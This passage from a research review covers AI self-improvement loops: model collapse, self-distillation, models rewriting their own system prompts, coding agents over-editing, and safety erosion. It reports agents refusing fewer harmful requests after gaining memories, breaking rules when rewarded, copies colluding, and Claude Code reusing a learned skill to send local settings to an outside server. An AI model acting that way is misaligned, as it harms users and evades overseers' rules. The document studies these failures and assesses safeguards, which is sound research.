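where p(c) is the probability that the model writes the program and r(c) is the probability that the gate accepts it. Song and colleagues prove that if the gate is equally likely to accept everything the model writes, the training data are the same as with no gate. For Qwen2.5-Coder in round five, 32.0% of the programs that passed the self-applied gate were valid by the researchers' standard, compared with 33.4% without a gate. The gate had stopped selecting for validity, although the model trained with it still scored higher on HumanEval+.

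Model collapse may not be the main cause of the decline. After a single round, Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score had already fallen from 58.2% to 26.7% without a gate and to 4.5% with the compile gate. Errors had no time to build up over generations, so the training itself probably overwrote some of what the model had previously learned. The comparison doesn't include a copy trained on 5,000 human-written programs, which would have helped to separate forgetting from collapse.

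Song and colleagues tested adding fresh data to a filtered training set: 250 verified programs per round, a 5% share. The model kept 18.0% of its initial score, compared with 24.7% without the addition. This single comparison doesn't show that fresh data is harmful, but a 5% share was not enough to prevent the decline.

### Preserving the ability to use hints

Forgetting is easier to see in self-distillation, a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. After each attempt at a task, the model writes a summary of what happened and whether it succeeded. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets this summary as a hint. Another copy, the student, learns to respond like the teacher without the hint. The trained student becomes the teacher in the next cycle.

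Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReSAIL* that two existing versions of this method, OEL and SDPO, often improved an agent at first and then made it worse. To find out why, they gave a 4-billion-parameter model the same hints after every cycle. In one version of OEL, its success rate with hints fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. The student had practised only without hints, so nothing in the training preserved its ability to use them, and this made it a poor teacher for the next cycle.

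ReSAIL changes what the model learns from. It trains the student only on the 5% of steps where the hint most changes the teacher's predictions. It also adds a penalty when the student's responses with the hint move away from the teacher's. With both changes, the success rate with hints rose from 58.9% to 70.3%. The agent's success without hints, which is what matters in use, also kept rising:

| Model and method | Untrained | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
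|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OEL | 39.6% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, OEL with ReSAIL | 39.6% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

*Success rates on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, without hints.*

With step selection but no penalty, the smaller model scored 61.5% after one cycle and 37.8% after three. With the penalty but no selection, its score rose more slowly, from 49.0% to 53.9%. Selection therefore accounts for most of the early gain, and the penalty prevents the later fall.

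It is less clear that the penalty works by preserving the use of hints. When Jin and colleagues applied it to the student's responses without hints, the final success rate was 65.9%, about the same as the 67.2% with the original penalty. Limiting how much the model changes in one cycle may be enough. Lin's penalties had a similar purpose and failed, but that model was learning from rewards instead of from a teacher.

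Averaged over all tasks and both model sizes, ReSAIL's lead over plain OEL grew from 5.0 points in the first cycle to 26.6 in the third. About two-thirds of that growth came from OEL getting worse, and the rest came from ReSAIL's average success rate rising by about 7 points. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the smaller model hardly improved with ReSAIL, scoring 63.3%, 64.0% and 64.0% in the three cycles.

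Jin and colleagues ran only three cycles of 30 updates each, which is a short test. The most stable setting in He and colleagues' experiments lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed. A fourth cycle could bring another gain, a plateau or a delayed decline. Jin and colleagues also tested each trained model three times but did not repeat the training, so the published spread covers only test noise.

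## Why some models stop revising themselves and others do not

Researchers usually decide in advance how many rounds a self-improvement loop will run, as Jin and colleagues did with their three training cycles. Stroganov let the models decide in the experiment where GPT-4o rewrote its system prompt 101 times.

### Fifty-four runs

Six models from four companies each started with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, and could hold test conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft. It then committed the draft as the next version, discarded it and tried again, or declared that no further change would help, which ended the run. Runs also ended at version 20, except for one extended GPT-4o run.

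Each model ran three times under each of three instructions. The *no-goal* instruction told the model that it could do whatever it liked with the tools. The *happiness* instruction asked it to create a happier version of itself, and the *improvement* instruction asked it to create a better one. The instructions did not define "happier" or "better".

| Model | No goal | Happiness | Improvement | Runs that stopped |
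|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 2 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1, 2, 7 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 2 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 6, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 20 | None | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3, 4, 5 | None | 11 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 4, 15 | None | None | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | None | None | 11% |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

*Versions at which the models declared themselves finished, out of three runs per instruction. The last row gives the share of runs that stopped.*

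The two Claude models stopped revising themselves in all 18 of their runs, usually by version three, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. That difference is too large to be chance. The order of the models in between is less certain. Grok-4, for example, stopped in six of its nine runs (67%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%.

### The model or the instruction

The Claude models stopped under every instruction. For the other four models, the instruction mattered about as much as the model. These four stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 under the happiness instruction and 1 of 12 under the improvement instruction. Their stopping rates ranged from 8% to 75% across instructions and from 11% to 67% across models. Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and only secondarily on the instruction, but including the Claude models in the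 averages makes the instruction look less important than it was for the other four.

This is unlikely to be chance. If the choice between no-goal and improvement instructions made no difference, the stops would be this concentrated under no-goal instructions only about one time in 1,000.

Some models also responded to the same instruction in opposite ways. Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 both always stopped when given no goal, but with the happiness instruction, Grok-4 still always stopped and GPT-5.1 never did. An engineer therefore has to test the particular combination of model and instruction. Models also differed in WhyLab's six-model test and in how much they lost by rewriting their own skills.

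Models without a goal stopped most often. Stroganov suggests that this is because they chose to write down values they already had, a task with a natural end. Models do seem to have settled habits when nobody gives them a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents told to "do what you want" built projects, investigated their own workings or philosophised. What an agent did depended on its model, and this pattern was stable across runs.

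Some models may also have stopped because their instructions gave them more permission to. All three instructions allowed stopping, but the no-goal instruction was the most permissive. It told the model that it might not want to do any of this, which was "also valid". The improvement instruction said only that stopping was "acceptable". Because the goal and the permission changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

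In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested the effect of permission directly, though on bug reports instead of self-revision. They gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 65.0% |
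| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 88.5% | 80.5% |

*Share of tasks in which the agent left the working code alone.*

The agents needed to be told that changing nothing counted as success. Asking them to check for the bug was not enough. Sonnet 4.6 detected that the bug was gone in about 80% of tasks whether or not the instruction mentioned changing nothing, but when the instruction didn't mention it, the model often edited the code anyway. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference. Permission to do nothing is therefore plausibly part of why the no-goal runs stopped.

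### Four ways of carrying on

The models that didn't stop kept revising in different ways.

GPT-4o *replaced wording*, not only in its 101-version run but under all three instructions, though the prompts kept naming the same core values.

Grok-4 added values under the improvement instruction. In one run, its prompt grew from one 78-word sentence to a 212-word list that included accessibility and mental health. By the fifth version, successive prompts shared more than 90% of their words. One new version only added "health literacy" to a list, and Grok-4 called this "a genuine step forward". There is always another value to add, and a test conversation is unlikely to show that adding it was a mistake.

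Under the happiness instruction, GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 as the model gave itself permission to feel glad, to like how it works and to relax into its constraints. The final prompt of one run also allowed it to "stop there without second-guessing", but the model never stopped revising itself in that run.

Gemini-3 Pro invented new personas both when it was trying to improve and when it was trying to become happier. In the improvement runs, it was a "Strategic Thought Partner" at version 5, a "High-Fidelity Cognitive Co-Processor" at version 10 and an "Insight Engine" at version 20. Successive prompts typically shared only about a quarter of their words. In the happiness runs, Gemini justified each persona by finding fault with the previous one. For example, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Any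 persona can be criticised in this way, so the process has no natural end.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite in one happiness run and revised mostly by deletion. Its prompt went from 371 words at version two to eight at version six: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Deletion has to end when the prompt runs out of words. But most Claude runs stopped long before that point, so this can't explain the general pattern.

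An engineer could impose a stopping rule from outside, but each form of revision needs a different one. A limit on length would have stopped GPT-5.1 but not GPT-4o, whose prompts stayed about the same length. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests monitoring edit size and stopping once the text is stable. This rule would work for GPT-5.5, which soon settled on nearly fixed wording when repeatedly rewriting abstracts of machine-learning papers. It would also have ended two of Grok-4's three improvement runs by about version 10. GPT-4o and Gemini would have kept going, because their edits stayed large.

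### What the later versions were worth

Stroganov ran blind comparisons of successive versions from five models' improvement runs, using test questions the models had written themselves. The results look different when the first prompt, which replaced an empty one, is separated from later versions.

| Model | First prompt against no prompt | Later version against the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 won, 0 lost, 1 drawn | 2 won, 1 lost, 1 drawn |
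| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 won, 2 lost, 0 drawn | 0 won, 1 lost, 1 drawn |
| Grok-4 | 0 won, 1 lost, 0 drawn | 4 won, 3 lost, 12 drawn |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 won, 2 lost, 0 drawn | 3 won, 6 lost, 7 drawn |
| GPT-4o | 0 won, 0 lost, 1 drawn | 0 won, 0 lost, 19 drawn |

*Results for the newer version. A draw means that the verdict changed with the order of the answers.*

Opus's newer versions won 7 of 10 comparisons overall, but five of those wins came from its first prompt. The two Claude models made only three later edits in these runs, and the six comparisons covering those edits produced two wins, two losses and two draws. This fits the idea that the models stopped when further revision no longer helped, but six comparisons are far too few to confirm it.

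Even a first prompt did not reliably help. Across the five models, it beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5. GPT-5.1 lost both of its comparisons, so its problems may have begun before its prompts grew long. Gemini was not included because Google no longer offered the model by then.

Each model in this test judged its own answers, which is a weakness. GPT-4o's verdict depended on the order of the answers every time and Opus's in only two of ten comparisons, but that difference could partly reflect how well each model judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), order significantly affected the verdict on 24 of 29 questions for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks GPT-4o itself eighth as a judge on one benchmark and 18th on another.

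Stroganov also used a second judge, which agreed with the first on 51 of the 60 comparisons between later versions. But the second judge was the same model without a self-written prompt, so it probably had the same weaknesses. Using one strong outside judge for every model would give a clearer answer.

### Stopping is not proof of quality

A program that always stopped after one round would match the Claude models' perfect record without testing anything. Some runs stopped after very little testing. GPT-4o stopped only once, after seven test conversations in the whole run, and GPT-5.1 once stopped at version four after four test conversations. Opus held at least 26 in every run.

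An agent can also stop revising while a bug remains. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried to fix the bug and failed. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left the faulty code unchanged in 77.3% of tasks. Telling it to change nothing if the bug was already fixed raised this to 93.6%, although the same instruction prevented needless edits to working code.

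*DoGBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off between models. In 117 cases, agents had to decide whether a product's documentation needed an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 made no edit in 30 of the 35 cases that needed none, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. But Opus missed 17 of the 82 cases that needed an edit, while GPT-5.5 missed 3.

At these rates, GPT-5.5 would make more correct decisions than Opus if over 77% of cases needed an edit, and fewer if the share were lower. A model that is reluctant to edit may therefore do better late in a self-improvement loop, when good changes are scarce, than early on.

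In practice, the model often decides alone when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks, the software that engineers use to build agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both end a run when the model replies without calling a tool, though Anthropic's also lets engineers cap the number of turns.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent asks to stop and a fixed program checks the request against the task's requirements and a record of the agent's work. That could work for the shop agent's bug fixes, but someone would first have to define "better" for an instruction like "create a better version of yourself".

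### Do models stop because they reject their own drafts?

Opus committed 25 of the 88 drafts it wrote, a rejection rate of 71.6%. Sonnet rejected 68.2%, Grok-4 18.1%, GPT-5.1 15.8% and GPT-4o 3.6%. Among these five models, those that rejected a larger share of their drafts stopped at least as often as those that rejected a smaller share. Gemini is the exception. It rejected 43.8% of its drafts but stopped in only two of its nine runs.

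Gemini rejected some drafts, but usually in favor of another draft rather than its current prompt. It wrote an average of 1.8 drafts per round, and 159 of its 161 rounds ended with a new version. To stop revising, a model has to choose its current prompt over every draft.

The rejection rate is also partly a result of stopping, because all the drafts a model wrote in the round when it stops count as rejected. Suppose a model writes two drafts in every round. If it commits one each time and never stops, its rejection rate is 50%. If it commits one in the first round and stops in the second, it has rejected three of its four drafts, or 75%, even though it was no pickier in the first round. This could explain some of the gap between Claude and the other models.

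Differences in testing may explain more about why some models stop revising themselves. Opus held an average of 14 test conversations per round and Sonnet held 18, while no other model averaged more than about five. On 13 occasions in the improvement runs, Opus also put the same question to two versions of its prompt. GPT-4o never did this in 531 conversations.

Stroganov considers the link between such comparisons and stopping unclear, because Gemini made five of them, one more than Sonnet, and never stopped under that instruction. But Gemini's were spread over 60 rounds and Sonnet's over seven, so Sonnet made them about seven times as often. Grok-4 is a better counterexample. It reused earlier questions 37 times, which could have shown whether earlier improvements had lasted, and it didn't stop in any of those runs.

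The questions a model asks its draft also matter. In one happiness run, Opus asked a draft version of itself what it would change about its prompt. The draft complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared too often, and Opus pointed out that the word wasn't in the prompt. GPT-4o asked its own draft how its day was going and what brought it joy. Almost any draft could answer those questions acceptably, so GPT-4o had little reason to reject it.

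All of this evidence is correlational. Thorough testing might cause a model to stop revising itself, or the same training might produce both habits. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by requiring every model to run the same tests before it commits a draft.

### Limits of the experiment

Each combination had only three runs, and a model that stops half the time would stop in all three one time in eight. The 20-version cap also affects the counts. Grok-4 ended one happiness run at version 20, so a slightly lower cap would have classed that run as never stopping. Its improvement runs ended at version 18 or 19 because they reached a technical limit on text length, and the model might have stopped on its own if they had continued.

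The companies' hidden settings could account for some of the differences between models. All runs also used the same software and sampling temperature. Claude helped Stroganov write the paper, which may have biased the interpretation, though the stopping counts come directly from the logs.

The models are also out of date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, and Anthropic announced a week earlier that Opus 4.5 would follow.

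### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on models released in 2026. Stroganov made 17 exploratory runs with seven other models but did not analyse or release those runs.

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five coding models to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The code was already in good shape: 50 short algorithms and 10 highly graded student programs. A simulated user made the same kind of vague request ten times in a row, and the models left the code unchanged after only 454 of the 3,000 requests. Most of the improvement in code quality came from the first request.

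The Claude models again stopped first on the algorithms. Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at the third request on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about the fifth. The three GPT models usually kept changing it until around the tenth and last request.

However, Opus 4.8 often started editing again when the user kept asking. It changed lines equal to 9.4 times the length of the original code before its first stop, and another 6.7 times afterwards. Its total of 16.1 is well above Sonnet 4.6's 9.7 and GPT-5.5's 9.9. An early first stop therefore doesn't guarantee fewer edits, though a model that stops early also has more requests left in which to resume. Stroganov ended each run as soon as the model declared itself finished, so his experiment can't show whether the older Claude models would have resumed too.

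Jiang and colleagues also report that on the student programs, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it wrote that no change was needed. This figure is less reliable because those turns were identified by a keyword search, which could have matched a reply such as "I fixed one method, and the code is now clean" that doesn't contradict the edit.

Newer models show more restraint when a task has a clear end. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful fixes by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks could be removed individually with the tests still passing, compared with 14% of a human developer's. Under a stricter check that also covered behaviour outside the tests,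 the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 points.

The amount of unneeded code a model wrote was almost unrelated to how many of these tasks it solved. But on DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks, models that solved more tended to leave more unneeded code.

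## Loss of safe behaviour while performance rises

The outcomes described so far concern how well an agent does its job and whether it is still editing itself. An agent can look fine on both measures while becoming more likely to do harm. Suppose customers rate the shop agent after every conversation, and the agent saves notes on what earned it five stars. It learns that refunds please customers, including those who have no right to one, and starts granting them. Its ratings rise and then level off, so an engineer who tracked only ratings would label the loop saturated and leave it running.

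The engineer needs a separate order parameter for safety to put this failure on a phase diagram. Researchers often use the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, or the *refusal rate*, the share it turns down. The two don't add up to 100%, because an agent can attempt something harmful and fail. An agent that refuses 60% of harmful requests and carries out half of the rest has an attack success rate of 20%. If practice raises that half to 80%, the attack success rate rises to 32%, although the refusal rate stays the same. An agent that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures, so the engineer also has to check how often it fails at harmless tasks.

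### Misevolution by four routes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

For memory and workflow, the researchers compared the same system before and after self-improvement. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, collected strategies over three rounds of ordinary software problems. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, used Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for short Python tasks. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code.

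| System | What changed | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | Memory | 99.4% to 54.4% | 0.6% to 20.6% |
| AFlow | Workflow | 36.3% to 5.6% | 54.4% to 83.1% |

AFlow's final workflow generates three answers and tends to pick the most detailed one. Nothing in the workflow looks dangerous, but in one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

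Changing the weights had a similar effect. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters became less safe after training on coding tasks they had set themselves, and so did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The evidence on tools shows serious weaknesses, but the agents may have had them from the start. Eight models each created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks had unsafe outcomes, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. Six models also had to decide whether to adopt software with hidden malicious code, and none refused more than 7.3% of the time. When Shao and colleagues told Qwen3-235B to refuse unsafe projects, its refusal rate rose from 7.3%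 to 69.0%, so it could detect many of the problems when prompted.

Safety eroded gradually in the self-trained Qwen models, over 200 training steps, but abruptly in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations. In the simulation, an agent with a memory behaved safely at first. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Safety was tested with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the result shows that one lucky reward can change an agent abruptly, but not how often that happens.

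A reminder in the prompt that memories are "for reference only" raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Harmless experience can be enough

SE-Agent's prompt was longer after it had gathered strategies, and a longer prompt might itself make a model behave less safely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, the two memory systems that Ye and colleagues had found to vary widely between runs. The agents built up memories from harmless tasks only, and then received harmful tasks.

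With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three test sets. On harmful browser tasks, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B. The average rise was 11.9 percentage points on the browser tasks, 7.7 on household tasks and 3.4 on the third set.

The researchers then repeated the browser and household tests with ReasoningBank on five of the models, and added a control in which extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. On the browser tasks, memories raised the attack success rate by an average of 12.2 points, while the extra instructions raised it by 1.4. On the household tasks, the corresponding changes were +6.5 and −0.7 points. Prompt length therefore explains little of the effect.

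Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In most of them, the memories described how to complete a task but not when not to act. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent write its commands in the right format, so the agent may have become more competent without becoming less cautious.

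The rates rose early and did not come back down, even in runs of more than 800 steps. They also rose with the number of memories the agent retrieved for each task, which makes that number a natural control parameter for a safety map. Memories of refusing harmful requests kept GPT-4o's attack success rate down, but the model then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### When breaking the rules pays

Unlike those agents, the ones in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) were rewarded for misbehaving. The paper argues that a self-improving agent can go through a phase transition, from following the rules it learned in training to doing whatever the environment rewards.

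In the main experiment, the model plays a role such as a baker who must buy flour only from store A, although store B is cheaper. The experiment used 16 such situations and 64 test prompts. The model's weights stayed fixed over six rounds, but each prompt included its earlier choices and their rewards, which were higher for breaking the rule. The researchers tested two models as released and after extra training to follow rules. The two training methods were GRPO and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

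| Round | Qwen3-8B | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, DPO | Llama, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 34.4 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 57.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 45.3 | 20.3 |

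*Percentage of prompts on which the model broke the rule.*

Violations became more common in all six columns, gradually except for an early jump in some. The largest rise usually came between rounds 1 and 2, when the agent first saw a record of rewards. After that, no rate rose by more than four prompts out of 64 in one round. This doesn't look like a tipping point, where the agent would change little until enough rewarded violations had built up and then switch quickly.

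The averages could still hide abrupt changes. If the baker switched permanently in round 2 and the engineer in round 5, the combined curve would slope gently, just as averaging hid the drops in Wang's individual runs. The choices in each situation, round by round, would show whether this happened.

Llama trained with DPO kept most of its advantage over the untrained model in the same round, with a violation rate 31 points lower at the start and 28 points lower at the end. Han and colleagues say the training's benefit was nearly erased, but they compare the final 45.3% with the 50.0% at which the untrained model began, and the untrained model also got worse. The benefit of GRPO grew from 42 to 53 points for Llama and shrank from 19 to 11 for Qwen. Training lowered the initial violation rate and often kept it below the untrained agent's, but did not stop it from rising.

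A second experiment gave Qwen3-8B easy mathematics problems, followed by hard ones that a tool could help with. With GRPO, its accuracy on the hard problems rose from 83% to 92% in the second round, although its tool use had already begun to fall. By round four, tool use had fallen from 8% to zero and accuracy had dropped to 54%. The researchers partly blame the loss of tool use, but if the agent used the tool on only 8% of the hard problems to begin with, this can explain at most 8 of the 29 points lost since round one.

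Violations can also spread between agents. In another test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude, and all eight then saw the choices and the rewards. If enough colluded, their capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, the colluders lost 20%. When success required two or four colluders, collusion increased over three rounds. When it required six or eight, collusion often nearly disappeared. In one game with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

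This is closer to tipping, since early success or failure pushed the same group towards opposite outcomes. But the payoff rule already contained a threshold, and each round's rate rests on only 56 decisions, from seven games with eight agents each. The word "collusion" may also suggest worse conduct than the games involved, since the agents in the published example chose whether to share information.

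### How an unsafe success becomes a skill

An agent can also carry harm from one user's task into another's. In one test, a user asked Claude Code to write a script that would send local settings, which can include passwords, to an outside server whenever someone switched to another version of a project. Claude Code wrote it, and a program called AutoSkill saved the method as a skill. In a new session, the request was only for a project's standard scripts, but Claude Code loaded the skill and sent the settings out again. Without the skill, it completed the same request safely.

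*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this process with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine malicious tasks alternate with nine related harmless ones, in groups of three. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session that keeps only the skill library. The researchers recorded whether an agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether it loaded that skill in a later task, and whether harm followed. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

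All four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results compare the software around the model. With EvoSkill, a method that learns from failures, 25% to 31% of the final harmless tasks led to harm, depending on the agent. With AutoSkill the range was 15% to 29%, and with a third method, SkillOpt, no agent caused harm. In some of the 15 combinations, the increase in harm was very small. For example, OpenClaw caused harm in two of 75 final tasks with a method called SkillsVote, and in one with no skills.

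Learning skills helped agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more malicious tasks in 17, so both must have increased in at least 11. An engineer who ranked the methods by usefulness would have missed the increase in malicious tasks completed.

For two of the combinations, Mao and colleagues also stopped the sequence at different points and ran the final tasks with the library as it was at that point.

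| Malicious tasks so far | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final tasks completed | 30.0% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Final tasks that led to harm | 16.0% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 41.3% |

*Averages for Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its built-in method.*

This loop's performance improves and then saturates, but its safety gets much worse after the first three malicious tasks and never recovers, which a map with only a performance axis would miss. The exact harm rates are doubtful, though, because they differ from those in the main experiment. Agents without skills caused almost no harm there, compared with 16.0% here. After the same sequence of tasks, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm in 16.0% of final tasks in the main experiment and 34.7% in this one.

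The three stages don't account for all the harm. With EvoSkill on Codex, at least 25% of the final tasks led to harm, but only 13% loaded a skill that the judge rated unsafe. Either the judge missed some unsafe skills or the harm arose in another way. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut average harm across all combinations from 13.1% to 1.5%, so the malicious tasks were still the main cause.

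That low figure can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents became less safe after harmless experience alone. They tested whether an agent would carry out a harmful request, while the final tasks here included no harmful requests. An agent can pass one test and fail the other, so a single safety axis may not be enough.

### What the safeguards changed

Mao and colleagues propose a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, a model looks for unsafe steps and deletes them or narrows their scope. When the agent needs a skill, SafeEvolve favours useful, low-risk ones, and it retires any skill that has repeatedly led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill still works. Tests on OpenClaw compared SafeEvolve with two existing safety tools and a control that managed skills by usefulness alone.

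| Safeguard | Final tasks that led to harm | Final tasks completed | Malicious tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 66.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% |

*Averages for AutoSkill and EvoSkill.*

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150 and completed far fewer of the harmless tasks. SecureClaw, which relies on fixed rules, looks like the better choice on these figures.

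The last column shows that OpenClaw completed 44.0% of the malicious tasks without any skills, and at least 66.0% with skills under every safeguard. The safeguards kept most of the harm from spreading to later tasks, but the agent with skills was still much more willing, or better able, to carry out a harmful request than the agent without them.

### Values on paper

The results of Stroganov's experiment with self-written system prompts seem more reassuring. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on. GPT-4o's prompts still contained them after more than 100 revisions. None of the 134 prompts that models wrote without an assigned goal contained any words from a list about deception, domination or seeking power.

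The finding about 100 revisions comes from a single run, and stated values were less stable elsewhere. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model stopped mentioning at least one of four values it had stated earlier: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty.

More importantly, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models would refuse a harmful request. The models also expressed similar values when he questioned them without a self-improvement loop. The prompts may therefore mostly repeat what the models learned in training and provide little evidence about the effects of revision.

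A value can disappear from a prompt while the behaviour remains. In its nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never named safety as a value, although the Claude models did include it as a rule. GPT-4o did name it as a value. In the browser tests by Zhao and colleagues, before the agents had any memories, Sonnet carried out 17% of the harmful requests and GPT-4o carried out 37%. On household tasks the order was reversed, with Sonnet at 30% and GPT-4o at 21%. Knowing which model named safety as a value would not have helped predict these results.

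Agents can also become more dangerous by using material that contains no bad values, as they did with AFlow's workflow and the harmless memories. Stroganov's models had nothing to gain by abandoning honesty, whereas the baker could save money by breaking a rule.

### How close the tests come to real use

Several of these experiments gave agents unusually strong incentives to misbehave. Han and colleagues always gave a higher reward for breaking the rule. Shao and colleagues wrote by hand the 40 histories that led models such as GPT-5 to put ratings before a customer's interests, though a shop that rewards its agent for customer ratings creates much the same incentive. In the skill experiments, half of the tasks that an agent learned from were malicious, and some methods counted harm as success. EvoSkill, for example, treated a refused malicious request as a failure to learn from, which probably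 helps explain why it raised the share of malicious tasks that each of the four agents completed. For Hermes, the share rose from 43.6% to 83.6%. AutoSkill also spread harm, even though it received no signal that counted harm as success.

The rates also don't measure how often an agent receives a harmful request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an increase in the attack success rate from 37% to 50% means about 13 extra harmful acts per million requests. The share of harmful requests could be far higher for an agent that reads email from strangers.

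The tests were short. The baker had six rounds and SE-Agent had three, while a deployed agent might revise itself for months. Longer runs could cause more damage, or they could give users time to notice and correct it.

Han and colleagues used only models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those in current agents. The other studies included larger models, but not the strongest ones of late 2026. Being safer at the start did not reliably protect a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest increase of the seven models on browser tasks (6 points) but the second largest on household tasks (8.9 points).

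Most of the verdicts came from other models. In the skill experiments, the main judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.3% of 450 tasks. It wrongly reported harm in 12 (4.4%) of the 270 tasks the annotators considered harmless. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the error rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower. But the judge is too imprecise to rank safeguards whose rates of harm are all between 4% and 8%.

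A better test would follow an agent in real use and keep a frozen copy of its first version. After each round of revision, both would receive the same new harmful and harmless requests in a sandbox, and people would check a sample of the verdicts. Engineers could then plot the difference between the two agents on each measure and see a fall in refusals even when the pass rate rose.

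## When improvement could accelerate without limit

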